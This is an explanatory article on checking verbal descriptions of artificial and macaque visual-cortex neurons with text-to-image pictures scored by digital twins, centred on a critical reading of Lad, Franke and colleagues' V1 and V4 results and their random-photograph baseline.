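# Testing descriptions of neurons with images generated from text

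## Neurons, response percentiles and images made from text

Researchers who study biological vision or artificial vision networks often describe a single neuron in words, for example as responding to vertical edges or to dogs' faces. Such a description implies how the neuron should respond to images it hasn't been tested on, and text-to-image models offer a fairly direct way to check this. A researcher turns the description into prompts, generates new pictures, and compares the neuron's response to them with its response to ordinary photographs. Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, built an automatic scoring procedure of this kind for neurons in artificial networks. Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, ran a similar test on neurons from the visual cortex of macaque monkeys, using a computer model in place of the animals.

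### Responses and selectivity

"Unit" here means a single neuron of either kind whose response to an image is reduced to one number, which requires some decisions.

A biological neuron signals with spikes, brief electrical pulses. Its response to an image is the number of spikes it fires in a short window after the image appears, or that number divided by the window's length, which is the firing rate. Karantzas, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, showed macaques a rapid series of images for 120 milliseconds each. For neurons in the cortical area V4, they counted spikes from 60 to 160 milliseconds after each image appeared, because the signal takes time to travel from the eye. Eight spikes in that window make a rate of 80 per second. The same image might produce five or eleven spikes the next time it is shown,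 so a decent estimate requires averaging over repeated showings. Many neurons also fire at a baseline rate when the screen is blank, so an image can lower the rate as well as raise it.

An artificial unit is a small calculation inside a neural network. It computes a weighted sum of the outputs of units in an earlier layer and usually passes that sum through a simple nonlinear function. The result is the unit's activation. In many vision networks, the unit repeats this calculation at each position across the image, producing a grid of numbers called a feature map. Kopf and colleagues averaged the numbers in the grid. Taking the maximum would also be defensible but could rank images differently, because a small pattern in one corner raises the maximum much more than the average.

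A unit is selective when its response depends systematically on what an image contains. In macaque visual cortex, Karantzas and colleagues found a continuum of selectivity, from neurons that are nearly silent for all but a few images to neurons whose firing rises or falls in response to most images.

Two cortical areas matter for the monkey experiments. V1, the primary visual cortex, is the first cortical area to receive signals from the eyes, and its neurons respond to edges and stripes of a particular orientation and width. V4 is a stage between V1 and the areas involved in object recognition, and its neurons respond selectively to colour, texture and curvature, among other properties, according to *Mapping curvature domains in human V4 using CBV-sensitive layer-fMRI at 3T*.

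Recordings show the difference between the areas. *Emergence of a contrast-invariant representation of naturalistic texture in macaque visual cortex* compared responses to natural-looking textures with responses to noise textures that lack their structure. It measured the difference as d′, the gap between the two sets of responses in units of their spread. The average d′ was −0.07 at recording sites in V1 and 0.50 at sites in V4. Even 0.50 is a modest preference. If the responses follow bell curves of equal width, a natural texture produces a stronger response than a noise texture in about 64 per cent of random pairings.

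V1 neurons also have a compact mathematical description, the Gabor function, roughly a patch of stripes that fades towards its edges. Lad and colleagues point out that V4 has no comparably general formula, and they propose using ordinary language instead.

### The response percentile

Raw responses are awkward to compare. Ten spikes may be a lot for one neuron and nothing special for its neighbour, and the activations of artificial units have no natural scale at all. Researchers therefore often rank an image against a reference set of natural images. The response percentile is the share of that set to which the unit responds less strongly than to the image in question:

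response percentile = 100 × (natural images with a weaker response) ÷ (all natural images in the set)

Suppose a researcher has a unit's responses to 1,000 photographs and to one generated image. The generated image draws a response of 14, which is stronger than the responses to 962 of the photographs, so its response percentile is 96.2. That is above the 95th percentile but below the 99th, for which the image would have to beat 990 photographs. By definition, a photograph picked at random lands above the 95th percentile about one time in twenty and above the 99th about one time in a hundred.

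The ranking discards the size of the response, which matters a great deal for some neurons. For example, a neuron might fire at most one spike for 980 of 1,000 photographs and between ten and twenty spikes for the other 20. A generated image that evokes two spikes would be at the 98th percentile, even though the response is far below the neuron's maximum. In a neuron with graded responses, an image at the same percentile would usually evoke a response much closer to the maximum.

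The choice of reference set also matters. Lad and colleagues ranked images against about 1.2 million photographs from ImageNet, a labelled collection, so their top one per cent contains about 12,000 photographs. They derived each description of what activates a neuron from its 15 most activating images, which make up the top 0.00125 per cent. An image can therefore reach the 99th percentile and still rank thousands of places below those 15, and they acknowledge that reaching the extreme tail is a weaker result than matching the original images. Contrast can also distort a ranking, since a high-contrast image may activate a neuron more strongly whatever it depicts. Karantzas and colleagues scaled all their images to the same overall contrast before ranking them, although they concede that this does not remove every effect of contrast.

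### Digital twins

Researchers cannot show a monkey 1.2 million photographs. The macaque sessions of Karantzas and colleagues included between 7,500 and 15,000 different images. To test more, researchers use a digital twin, a neural network trained on recordings to predict how a particular biological neuron will respond to any image.

A typical twin has a core shared by all the recorded neurons and a separate readout for each one. The core turns an image into a large set of visual features, and it often starts as a network already trained to classify photographs. Each readout finds the location in the image that corresponds to its neuron's receptive field, the patch of the visual field in which a stimulus affects the neuron's firing. It then combines the features at that location into a predicted spike count.

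To train the model, researchers run the images from the experiment through it, compare the predicted spike counts with the recorded ones, and adjust the weights to reduce the mismatch. A common measure of mismatch is the Poisson loss, λ − n log λ, where λ is the predicted count and n is the recorded count. This formula omits a term that does not depend on the prediction, and it is smallest when λ equals n. The loss suits spikes because their variability tends to grow with their number. It penalizes a prediction of one spike when the neuron fired three much more than a prediction of 20 when it fired 22.

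Researchers test the twin on images held back from training. Karantzas and colleagues showed each of these images 20 to 50 times, averaged the recorded responses, and computed the correlation between the averages and the twin's predictions. A correlation of 1 means a perfect positive linear relation, and 0 means no linear relation. They kept neurons with a correlation above 0.4. At 0.4, the predictions account for about 16 per cent (0.4 squared) of the variation in a neuron's average responses. This threshold is fairly low for judging one neuron, but workable for drawing conclusions about a population.

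Scores from different laboratories are hard to compare directly. Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025) built digital twins of mouse visual cortex in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*. They divided each correlation by an estimate of the best score a perfect model could reach, given the noise in the recordings. This correction raises the figure, so a corrected 0.6 corresponds to an uncorrected score below 0.6.

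A twin's score on held-out photographs shows only how well it predicts responses to photographs. Wang and colleagues call generalisation beyond the training material a major challenge, because models trained on natural videos have tended to do badly on artificial stimuli. They made progress by pooling recordings from eight mice. With 16 minutes of natural video from a new mouse, their model predicted responses to drifting striped patches with a median corrected correlation above 0.55, while models trained on that mouse alone needed more than an hour of video to do as well. Pictures from a text-to-image model resemble photographs far more than drifting stripes do, but they are still a different kind of image from those in the training set, and a twin could be wrong about them in ways that its test score would not reveal. *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction* (2026) reports a related limit for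 twins of mouse V1, whose accuracy at predicting responses was informative about their internal representations but did not fully characterise them.

A twin's output is a prediction. Measuring the neuron's actual response requires showing the image to the animal and counting spikes. Neuroscientists have done this for optimised images, which a computer adjusts step by step to raise a neuron's response, but Lad and colleagues did not do it for the images they generated from text.

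Artificial units don't have this problem. The researcher has the whole network and can run an image through it and read off the unit's activation directly, without a substitute model. The same image always gives the same activation, so there is no noise to average away. A researcher can query a digital twin just as exactly, but the result describes the twin, and the neuron may respond differently.

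### What a text-to-image model does with a prompt

A text-to-image model produces an image from a written prompt. Its text encoder first converts the words into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent their meaning. A diffusion model, the type behind Stable Diffusion and FLUX, then starts from random noise and removes it step by step, using the embeddings at each step to bring the image closer to the prompt. Many of these models work on a compressed version of the image to save computation, as *Quality-Aware Modulation for Diffusion Transformers* (2026) explains. Different starting noise produces a different image, so a single prompt can yield dozens of them.

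How much of the prompt the image reflects matters when testing a description. The experiments in *Text-to-Image Models Need Less from Text Encoders Than You Think* (2026) replaced the usual embeddings with simpler ones that hold only the meanings of individual words and their order, and the images were about as good and as faithful to the text as before. Geometry is harder to convey. Lad and colleagues note that their image generator could not draw an edge at the exact angle that a given V1 neuron prefers. The model also has to fill in whatever the prompt leaves open, such as the background, the lighting and the camera angle, and a unit may respond to any of these.

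### How new images can contradict a description

Descriptions of units usually begin with the images that activate them most. A person or a language model looks for what these images have in common and writes it down, but several descriptions nearly always fit. If every top image showed a brown dog on grass, for example, "dog", "brown fur" and "green background" would fit equally well, and studying the same images for longer would not show which was right. Kopf and colleagues add that the most activating images reflect only the extreme end of a unit's behaviour, so a description can match them closely and still misdescribe what the unit does at lower activations.

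New images can separate the candidates. Prompts written from the description "dog" can put dogs on sofas, in snow and in swimming pools, with coats of any colour. If the unit was responding to the grass, most of these pictures should produce responses at unremarkable percentiles, which would be evidence against the description. Lad and colleagues call a short verbal description of the features thought to drive or suppress a unit a semantic hypothesis. The test rests on their principle that such a hypothesis "is only as credible as the predictions it licenses."

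The test uses generated images because natural image collections that isolate an arbitrary concept are hard to find, as *LINE* (2026) observes in its account of CoSy. The test assumes that if a label is accurate, the unit should respond significantly more strongly to generated images of the labelled concept than to control images, which in CoSy are random natural photographs.

Researchers can use a digital twin to predict a neuron's responses, probably better than any sentence could, and to identify the images that drive the neuron, without learning what those images share. *Compact deep neural network models of the visual cortex* (Cowley, Stan and colleagues, 2026) describes the computations of such networks as buried beneath millions of parameters. *A simplified minimodel of visual cortical neurons* treats a statement such as "V1 neurons are edge detectors" as a very simple predictive model,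 which researchers can judge by its accuracy on new stimuli. With generated images, they can test a sentence about fur or glossy spheres in the same way.

A test can fail because the description is wrong, because the image model drew it badly or, for a biological neuron, because the twin mispredicted the response. A high response can also be misleading. If the image model habitually puts dogs on grass, a unit that responds to grass will seem to respond to dogs, which is a good reason to vary the scenes in the prompts. Units may also react to something peculiar to generated images, whatever the images depict. Kopf and colleagues looked for this in four image-classification networks, using 50 output units from each, where the correct description is the name of the class. The units responded slightly more strongly to generated pictures of their class than to real photographs of it, but the two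 sets of responses overlapped heavily.

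## Turning a monkey neuron's preferred images into prompts for new ones

Lad and colleagues ran the same automated procedure on 643 macaque neurons, 438 from V1 and 205 from V4. For each neuron, a digital twin ranks photographs by predicted response. A language model condenses captions of the top-ranked photographs into a semantic hypothesis and writes prompts from it. A text-to-image model turns each prompt into a new picture, and the twin then predicts the neuron's response to it. Nobody edits the text for individual neurons, so the researchers' choices affect it mainly through the instructions they gave the models, which they print in full.

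### The digital twins

The recordings and the twins come from Karantzas and colleagues, whose study shares several authors with this one. They trained the twins on about 19,200 ImageNet photographs. The monkeys saw the photographs in greyscale during the V1 recordings and in a mixture of colour and greyscale during the V4 recordings.

The V1 and V4 twins have different cores because earlier work had matched early layers of image-classification networks to V1 and deeper layers to later visual areas. For V1, the researchers took features from an early layer of the photograph classifier ConvNeXt V2 and trained it further on the recordings. For V4, they used a deeper layer of another classifier, ResNet50, left it unchanged, and trained only the readouts on the recordings. This ResNet50 had been adversarially trained, meaning it had learned to classify photographs correctly even when their pixels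 were slightly altered to mislead it. For both areas, the final prediction is the average of five models trained from different random starting points.

Lad and colleagues kept only the neurons whose twins exceeded the correlation threshold of 0.4. They report that 84 per cent of the recorded V1 neurons and 52 per cent of the V4 neurons passed. The V4 figure agrees with the 205 of 394 neurons in the companion study, but the V1 figure is probably a mistake. Karantzas and colleagues report that 443 of 453 V1 neurons passed, which is 98 per cent. In a 2025 preprint of their study, they gave the same counts as 84 per cent, and Lad and colleagues seem to have repeated that error. The 438 V1 neurons that Lad and colleagues used would be about 97 per cent of 453.

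The loss of nearly half the V4 neurons matters more. A reviewer of the companion study thought it large enough to cast doubt on the V4 results. Karantzas and colleagues replied that V4 tuning is more complex and that their models lacked some information, such as the parts of each image outside the cropped region and the images shown just before. They argued that restricting the analysis to well-predicted neurons protects it from these weaknesses. That is reasonable for claims about those neurons, but the excluded neurons might also be harder to describe in words, so a success rate for the 205 may not hold for V4 as a whole.

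The procedure also depends on the twins predicting extreme responses accurately, which an overall correlation does not guarantee. For each neuron, Karantzas and colleagues took the held-out test image with the highest predicted response and checked where its recorded response ranked among the test images. It generally ranked high, although there were only 75 test images for V1 and 150 for V4. They also passed the top images from the large screening to separately trained models, which for V4 had a completely different architecture. These models placed the images in the top percentiles too. But they were trained on the same recordings, so they could share any errors that came from the recordings.

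### From 1.2 million photographs to 15

The screening set was the 1,281,167 photographs in ImageNet's training set. Predicting the response of each of the 643 neurons to every photograph gives about 824 million predictions. Lad and colleagues report that all their graphics-card computations finished within an hour on a single card.

Before the screening, Karantzas and colleagues masked each photograph so that the model saw mainly the region around the receptive fields. They then rescaled the pixel values to give every image the same ℓ2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values:

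rescaled image = c × image ÷ ‖image‖₂

The constant c was 12 for V1 and 40 for V4. Rescaling raises the contrast of a hazy photograph and lowers that of a stark one. Some effects of contrast remain, because two images with equal norms can distribute contrast differently, for example along one sharp edge or across a fine texture.

For each neuron, Lad and colleagues took the 15 photographs with the highest predicted responses. If the neuron fired enough at baseline to show suppression, they also took the 15 with the lowest predicted responses and used them to make images meant to suppress it.

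A description of 15 photographs is useful only if the photographs have something in common. Karantzas and colleagues tested whether a neuron's preferred images are alike, using computer-rendered scenes of textured objects and DreamSim, a model of how similar two images look to people. They included only neurons with graded responses, not those that respond to only a few images. For each neuron, they compared the ten most activating scenes with one another and with random scenes. The top scenes were significantly more alike in all 168 V4 neurons tested and in 293 of 315 V1 neurons. This suggests that a neuron's preferred images usually share a feature, though it might be hard to put into words.

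### Why the model compares captions

Lad and colleagues turn each of the 15 photographs into text and have a model compare the texts, a shift from vision to language that they call their key insight. The alternative was to give all the photographs to a model that accepts images and have it name the common feature. They cite earlier studies in which such models performed poorly when comparing many images at once, especially when the common feature had no ready name, such as an orientation or the shape of a contour. These models also tend to focus on the object or the type of scene. If the 15 photographs showed birds, teapots and car wheels with the same curved edge, a model given the pictures might report three kinds of object and miss the curve. Language models are much better at finding what several passages of text have in common.

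It does place a heavy burden on the captions, because a detail that a caption omits cannot appear in the hypothesis. An ordinary caption such as "a dog in a park" would be nearly useless. Lad and colleagues used Gemini 3.0 Pro, a Google model that accepts images and text, and instructed it to write one paragraph about each photograph "as if someone must recreate the image from your words alone". The paragraph had to specify:

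- exact shades of colour, along with materials and textures
- the positions, distances and overlaps of objects, and their orientation
- the proportions of objects relative to the whole image
- lighting and shadows

Gemini received each photograph behind a black circular border. It had to describe only what was visible within the border, without interpretation, starting with the dominant elements and moving on to finer details. One caption of a rainbow lorikeet describes the colour of each part of the plumage, the curve of the beak, the water droplets on the feathers and the width of the branch compared with the bird's body.

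The researchers checked the captions by giving them to Imagen 4.0, Google's text-to-image model, and comparing each regenerated picture with its original. They used DINOv3, a vision model, to convert each picture into an embedding of its visual content. They then measured the cosine similarity between the two embeddings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. As a baseline, they also measured each regenerated picture's similarity to 100 randomly chosen photographs.

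The regenerated pictures were much closer to their originals than to the random photographs, for both the colour images used with V4 and the greyscale images used with V1. They preserved the lorikeet's posture and colouring, a German shepherd's breed and position, and a car wheel's orange colour, though fine details varied.

This test is easy to pass. If a caption gave the right species and pose but the wrong curve for the beak, the picture generated from it would still resemble the original far more than a random photograph does, even though the curve might be what drives the neuron. The test shows that the captions retain much of what is in a picture, but it doesn't show that they retain the features that matter to a particular neuron.

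Lad and colleagues also calculated how similar each pair of neurons was in three ways: from the neural activity that their top images evoked, from the DINOv3 embeddings of those images, and from embeddings of the captions. They then correlated the similarities based on neural activity with those based on each kind of embedding. In V4, the correlation was 0.52 for the image embeddings and 0.36 for the caption embeddings. In V1, it was 0.62 and 0.51. Some information that distinguishes the neurons therefore seems to be lost between image and text, although part of the loss may come from the fairly small language model that produced the caption embeddings.

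### One hypothesis, written once

Gemini next had to combine the captions of a neuron's 15 most activating images into a short paragraph that named, in concrete terms, the visual features the images share. The prompt gives "a thin curved metallic edge" as preferable to "a tool". This discourages naming objects and makes for a better test, since a text-to-image model can put such an edge on many things that are not tools.

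The paragraph also had to state the neuron's invariances, the properties that can change without reducing the response much, such as the object's identity, material or lighting. Gemini had to infer these from what varied among the 15 photographs. If the preferred shape appeared in wood, glass and fur, material would probably count as an invariance. With so few examples, some of these inferences are bound to be guesses.

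Further instructions covered the feature's size, placement, orientation and colour, the colour of the background, and the contrast between the two colours. One sentence had to give the feature's approximate size and position in the frame, such as 25 to 50 per cent of the image's height and near the centre. The prompt ended with an example answer about a neuron that responds to a dark object on a pale background.

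It is less clear whether Gemini received anything to compare these captions with. Lad and colleagues write in their methods that it looked for features distinguishing the 15 most activating images from the 15 least activating. But the prompt in their appendix includes only captions of strongly activating images, and elsewhere they describe analysing the two sets separately. If Gemini received only one set, its description of the neuron's preference could wrongly include something common in photographs generally, such as a blurred background. The generated images would then have blurred backgrounds too, and a strong response to them would not reveal the error.

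Gemini wrote each hypothesis once and never revised it based on the neuron's responses, unlike some automated agents, which revise theirs after each test. The later images are therefore a fair test, because nobody had adjusted the description to fit them, but any errors in the description also go uncorrected.

Compressing 15 captions into a one-paragraph hypothesis weakened the match with neural activity in V1 but not in V4. In the comparison of neuron pairs, embeddings of the full captions and of the hypotheses both had a correlation of 0.36 with neural activity in V4. In V1, the correlation fell from 0.51 for the captions to 0.23 for the hypotheses. The V1 hypotheses name the expected kinds of feature, such as oriented edges and bands of a particular width, but apparently not precisely enough to distinguish one neuron from another.

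### Fifteen prompts and fifteen pictures

Gemini wrote 15 detailed descriptions of new images from each hypothesis. The instructions let it change only the properties that the hypothesis said could vary. For example, if these were the object's identity and material, the same form could appear in a beetle or a doorknob, but the feature's size and colour and the background colour had to stay the same. This restriction is sensible because an image that departed from the hypothesis could not fairly count as evidence against it.

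The descriptions had to express positions, orientations and sizes in ordinary language, without numbers or coordinates. Where a hypothesis gave a range of sizes, they had to use the lower end. If a feature was said to occupy 20 to 60 per cent of the image, every prompt would call for a size of about 20 per cent, leaving most of the range untested. Lad and colleagues may have wanted to offset image models' tendency to draw the main subject too large.

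Imagen 4.0 produced one square image from each prompt, giving each neuron 15 images meant to activate it. The researchers told Imagen to leave out text, numbers, labels and measurements, among other things, presumably because it can print a prompt's proportions on the image. One image per prompt is too few to separate the effect of the prompt from that of the random starting noise, but with 15 prompts per neuron, a single failure does little harm.

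### The affine search

Lad and colleagues found that the hypotheses usually captured which features drive a neuron but often did not specify their position, scale or orientation. An image can therefore contain the right feature and still fail to drive the neuron strongly because the feature is tilted, slightly too large or off to one side. The problem is most serious in V1, where many neurons respond strongly only to edges within a narrow range of angles, which Imagen cannot target.

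They therefore made altered copies of every generated image and kept the one with the highest predicted response. Each alteration is an affine transformation, which moves a point p in the image to a new point p′:

p′ = s·R(θ)·p + t

Here R(θ) is a rotation by the angle θ, s is a change of scale and t is a shift. The search covered all angles from 0 to 360 degrees, scales from 0.9 to 1.1, and shifts of up to 1.5 per cent of the image's extent in each direction. Mirrored parts of the image filled any gaps at the borders. The researchers also ran the search on random photographs to see how much it could achieve without a relevant description.

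The ranges for shift and scale are small. The V4 twin takes images 100 pixels wide, so a shift of 1.5 per cent is only a pixel and a half, and rescaling could not correct a feature drawn at twice its proper size. Rotation can change the image far more, and it can alter a feature's position as well as its angle. If the image turns about its centre, a full rotation carries a glossy sphere 20 pixels from the centre around a circle 40 pixels across, and the search can stop wherever the neuron responds most.

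Full rotation also means that the test provides almost no evidence about orientation. If a V1 neuron prefers horizontal edges but the hypothesis is that it prefers vertical ones, the search could turn the generated edges by 90 degrees and the hypothesis would pass. In effect, the test checks only whether the neuron responds to that kind of edge at some angle. Lad and colleagues applied the same rotations to V4 to keep the procedure uniform, although their results suggest that orientation generally matters less there. They also noticed that newer language models described spatial arrangements better than older ones, and they expect this kind of correction to become less necessary.

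### A neuron that responds to eye-like forms

The photographs that most activate one V4 neuron contain a prominent, high-contrast form that looks like an eye, and Gemini's hypothesis, written from the captions alone, identified this form. Karantzas and colleagues also found eye-like configurations among the preferred images of several V4 neurons. Reviewers of *Deep learning-driven characterization of single cell tuning in primate visual area V4*, which used optimised images, noted "apparently eye-like motifs" in that study.

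The instructions were meant to prevent labels like "eye". In describing their method, Lad and colleagues prefer "a glossy, dark, spherical form with a bright specular highlight", the highlight being the small spot where a shiny surface reflects a light source. Prompts for "an eye" would produce faces and animals, with eyelids, lashes and skin, whereas prompts for a dark, glossy sphere could also produce berries, beads or wet pebbles. Strong responses to these objects would show that the neuron can respond strongly without an eye in the image.

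Imagen's images for this neuron showed round, glossy forms with bright highlights, surrounded by organic textures. They looked much like the original photographs, and the twin predicted responses high in the neuron's range. But because the surroundings were organic too, the images did not fully separate the effect of the glossy sphere from that of the skin-like texture around it. Glossy spheres on metal or plain paper would have better shown which of the two the neuron needs.

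The neuron responds to eye-like forms on backgrounds of various colours, but Lad and colleagues report that the generated images also did not fully reflect this. They don't trace the cause, which may lie in the prompt for writing image descriptions. That prompt allows variation along the stated invariances but also requires strict adherence to the background colour in the hypothesis. If a hypothesis listed typical background colours, as the instructions for writing hypotheses required, Gemini may have treated them as fixed. The images would then have left the neuron's tolerance for other colours largely untested, even if the hypothesis had stated it correctly.

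### Choosing the wording of the prompts

Lad and colleagues developed the hypothesis prompt by testing and revising it on a small set of held-out V4 neurons. This reduces the risk of fitting the wording to the neurons later used as evidence. V1 neurons provide a further check, since they played no part in the tuning and the same prompt still recovered their well-known preference for oriented edges.

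The researchers did not systematically test how much the results depend on the wording, and they say their findings are conditional on the final template. The template's example answer, about a dark object on a pale background, might encourage Gemini to describe other neurons in terms of dark and light. Requiring a size for every feature could lead Gemini to give a precise-looking figure even when the feature's size varies across the 15 photographs. Gemini also ran at a temperature of 1.0, which leaves some randomness in its choice of words, so a second run on the same captions could yield a different hypothesis.

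Other groups could examine this without recording from another monkey. The paper gives the prompts and model settings, and Karantzas and colleagues have released the twins' predicted responses to the ImageNet photographs, along with code for running the twins. Other groups could use the predicted responses to find each neuron's top images, then rewrite its hypothesis with different instructions. They could then run the twins to predict responses to pictures generated from the new hypotheses.

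## How strongly the generated images were predicted to drive monkey neurons

In V4, the digital twins predicted that pictures made from the hypotheses would drive 197 of the 205 neurons above the 95th response percentile and 173 above the 99th. In V1, the figures were 421 and 353 of 438 neurons. As a baseline, Lad and colleagues ran randomly chosen photographs through the same affine search, and these drove very few neurons as high.

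| Area | Response percentile | Neurons passing with generated images | Neurons passing with random photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4 | above 90th | 99.5% (204) | 33.2% (68) |
| V4 | above 95th | 96.1% (197) | 8.8% (18) |
| V4 | above 99th | 84.4% (173) | 0.0% (0) |
| V1 | above 90th | 98.4% (431) | 43.1% |
| V1 | above 95th | 96.1% (421) | 8.1% |
| V1 | above 99th | 80.6% (353) | 0.7% |

The percentages cover only neurons whose twin was accurate enough. In V4, this excludes 189 of the 394 recorded neurons, which were not tested and so can't be counted as failures. The 197 successes at the 95th percentile are exactly half of the recorded V4 neurons. In V1, the 421 successes are about 81 per cent of the recorded neurons if 84 per cent passed the accuracy threshold, as Lad and colleagues report, or about 93 per cent if 453 were recorded, as the companion study reports.

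All the figures are for images after the affine search. The generated images reportedly produced extreme responses even before the search, but the paper gives no percentages for that stage, so it is unclear how many of the 197 neurons needed it. The paper also reports that the search helped less in V1 than in V4, and interprets this as a sign that language describes orientation coarsely. This is a little puzzling, because if the descriptions leave out the angle of an edge, a search through all angles should help V1 neurons more than V4 neurons.

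### Fifteen attempts per neuron

Lad and colleagues attribute the whole gap between the two columns of their results table to the content of the hypotheses. This is right only if they scored both columns in the same way, and the table's caption gives reason to doubt that they did. According to the caption, each neuron had 15 generated images and passes if the best of them exceeds the threshold.

Fifteen attempts make a large difference. If a single image has a chance q of exceeding a threshold, the chance that at least one of 15 independent images exceeds it is:

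1 − (1 − q)¹⁵

By definition, a random ImageNet photograph has a probability q of 0.10 of passing the 90th percentile, 0.05 of passing the 95th and 0.01 of passing the 99th. The best of 15 such photographs should therefore pass these thresholds for about 79, 54 and 14 per cent of neurons, even without an affine search. At the 95th percentile, that would be about 110 of the 205 V4 neurons, but the paper reports 18. The search should raise the figure further, since it keeps the best of many altered copies. So the baseline can't be the best of 15 random photographs.

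The rest of the paper does not make clear which statistic this is. The figure for the V4 population plots the median percentile, while the methods refer to the "best-augmented generated images", which could mean the best copy of each picture or the best picture overall. The methods also place the random photographs' percentiles near the middle of the ImageNet distribution, which is hard to reconcile with a third of V4 neurons exceeding the 90th percentile. The paper doesn't give the number of random photographs per neuron. Code would resolve these questions, but the project page of Lad and colleagues lists it only as "coming soon".

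The V4 baseline percentages correspond to whole numbers of neurons, 68 and 18 of 205, which suggests that each neuron received a single pass or fail. Pooling all the random images would probably not have given percentages that match whole neurons so closely. In V1, 8.1 per cent does not match any whole number out of 438, because 35 neurons would be 8.0 per cent and 36 would be 8.2. It does match 36 of 443, the number of V1 neurons that Karantzas and colleagues kept in the companion study. The V1 baseline may therefore come from a slightly different set of neurons, though a difference of five would hardly matter.

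Each neuron's single pass-or-fail result could be based on one random photograph or on the median of several. If it was based on one, about six of the 643 neurons should exceed the 99th percentile even without the search. The paper reports none in V4 and about three in V1. Chance could explain that shortfall, but then the search would have more than tripled the share of neurons exceeding the 90th percentile in both areas without increasing the share exceeding the 99th.

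The numbers fit better if the baseline is a median of 15 images. Such a median exceeds a threshold only if at least eight of the images do, so very high medians are rare. If searching through copies of one random photograph is as good as taking the best of k unaltered random photographs, and all neurons behave alike, then a median baseline implies a k of about six in both areas at the 90th percentile and about eight at the 95th. These values don't agree perfectly, but they are much closer than under the single-photograph reading, where k falls from about four or five at the 90th percentile to below one at the 99th.

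If Lad and colleagues also scored the generated images by their median, the comparison is fair and the result is stronger than the caption implies. For 84.4 per cent of V4 neurons, at least eight of the 15 generated images would be in the top one per cent. This seems the most likely reading, since the figure plots medians and the same code probably produced both columns, but it would mean the caption is wrong, or at least badly worded.

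The less favourable possibility is that they scored the generated images by the best of 15 and the random photographs by a median. A fair baseline would then have to take the best of 15 random photographs after the search, and its height depends on k:

| Assumed value of the search (k) | Best-of-15 baseline at the 99th percentile | Remaining gap in V4 | Remaining gap in V1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no help) | 14% | 70 points | 67 points |
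| 2 | 26% | 58 points | 55 points |
| 6 | 60% | 25 points | 21 points |
| 8 | 70% | 14 points | 11 points |

These figures assume that a neuron's 15 photographs are independent and that the search helps equally at every threshold. It may help less at the highest thresholds, because turning a photograph that lacks the right feature cannot produce an extreme response. The gap would disappear only if the search were worth about 12 photographs in V4 or 11 in V1, so the result at the 99th percentile probably holds, though the effect may be much smaller.

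The 95th-percentile result, reported in the paper's abstract, is more fragile. With k at six, the best of 15 random photographs would pass that threshold for 99 per cent of neurons, a higher share than the generated images achieved.

### A stricter comparison

Random photographs are not an ideal comparison for pictures from Imagen, regardless of how the researchers scored them. The instructions for writing hypotheses asked for a feature's size, position, and contrast with the background. Pictures that follow such a description tend to have one prominent object or pattern near the centre. In a random photograph, the neuron's receptive field may contain only sky or grass. Some of the gap could therefore come from how the pictures are composed rather than from the feature they show.

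Pictures generated from other neurons' hypotheses would be a stricter baseline, because they come from the same generator, follow the same kind of prompt and have a similarly prominent feature, but one hypothesised for a different neuron. If a V4 neuron's own pictures reached the top one per cent and the pictures for other V4 neurons did not, the result could be attributed to that neuron's particular description.

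This comparison would take little computation. Running all 3,075 pictures for the V4 neurons through all 205 twins takes about 630,000 predictions, compared with 824 million for the original screening of both areas. The affine search would multiply that number, but it would do so for any baseline. The comparison could be especially informative in V1, where a clear edge that the search can turn to any angle might excite a large share of neurons. If so, "responds to an oriented edge" would pass the test for nearly all of them and give very little information about any particular neuron.

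### The top one per cent and the top 15

Lad and colleagues did not compare the generated pictures with the 15 photographs each hypothesis was based on, though they call that comparison a natural next step.

The size of the difference depends on the shape of a neuron's response distribution. If the responses to ImageNet follow a bell curve, the 99th percentile is 2.3 standard deviations above the mean and the 15th-ranked photograph is 4.2. An image at the 99th percentile would then exceed the mean response by a little over half as much as the 15th-ranked photograph does.

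Many neurons' responses have a longer upper tail than a bell curve. Lad and colleagues measure this with skewness, which is zero for a symmetrical distribution and grows as the upper tail gets longer. They class a neuron as sparse if its skewness is 2 or more. An exponential distribution, in which high responses become steadily rarer, has a skewness of exactly 2. If a neuron's responses followed this distribution, starting from zero, an image at the 99th percentile would produce only about 40 per cent of the response to the 15th-ranked photograph. Real neurons won't follow either curve exactly, but the examples show roughly how far responses can rise above the 99th percentile.

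Sparse neurons make up 39 of the 205 in V4 and 95 of the 438 in V1. The paper includes them in the activation totals but does not give their pass rates separately.

Without a description, someone would have to search about 100 random photographs, on average, to find one that reaches the 99th percentile, and about 85,000 to find one that ranks among the top 15. A description that yields an image just reaching the 99th percentile is therefore useful, but one that captured everything the neuron responds to should do far better.

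Requiring a full match may be too strict. The 15 photographs were selected from 1.2 million, and some probably rank so high partly because of errors in the twin. Generated pictures with slightly lower predicted responses might therefore drive the real neuron equally well. A sensible measure would be the average predicted response to a neuron's generated pictures divided by the average for its top 15 photographs. Ratios of 0.9 and 0.4 would lead to very different views of the same description, and both could occur at the 99th percentile.

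### Whether the pictures preserve the differences between neurons

Lad and colleagues used representational similarity analysis to examine whether a picture suits one neuron better than another, which a high response does not show. This method compares two ways of describing a set of neurons by checking whether the same pairs of neurons are similar in both.

The analysis represents each neuron by a list of numbers. In the version based on neural activity, the list contains the whole population's predicted responses to that neuron's most activating photographs, averaged over the photographs. For V4, the list has 205 entries, one per neuron. The correlation between two neurons' lists measures how similar the neurons are, so two neurons count as similar if their most activating photographs evoke similar patterns across the population. Comparing every pair gives 20,910 similarities in V4 and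 95,703 in V1.

The researchers repeated the calculation with each neuron's generated pictures instead of its photographs, then correlated the two sets of similarities, pair by pair. A correlation of 1 would mean that the generated pictures reproduced the similarities perfectly, up to a change of scale. If Imagen's pictures had evoked much the same pattern regardless of the hypothesis, the correlation would have been near zero.

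It was 0.49 in V4 and 0.25 in V1. The project page gives 0.52 for V4, perhaps from an earlier version of the analysis. The correlations for the intermediate steps help to show where the information goes:

| What stands for each neuron | Correlation with neural activity, V4 | Correlation with neural activity, V1 |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings of its top photographs | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| Embeddings of the captions | 0.36 | 0.51 |
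| Embeddings of the hypothesis | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| Embeddings of the generated pictures | 0.43 | 0.34 |
| Predicted neural responses to the generated pictures | 0.49 | 0.25 |

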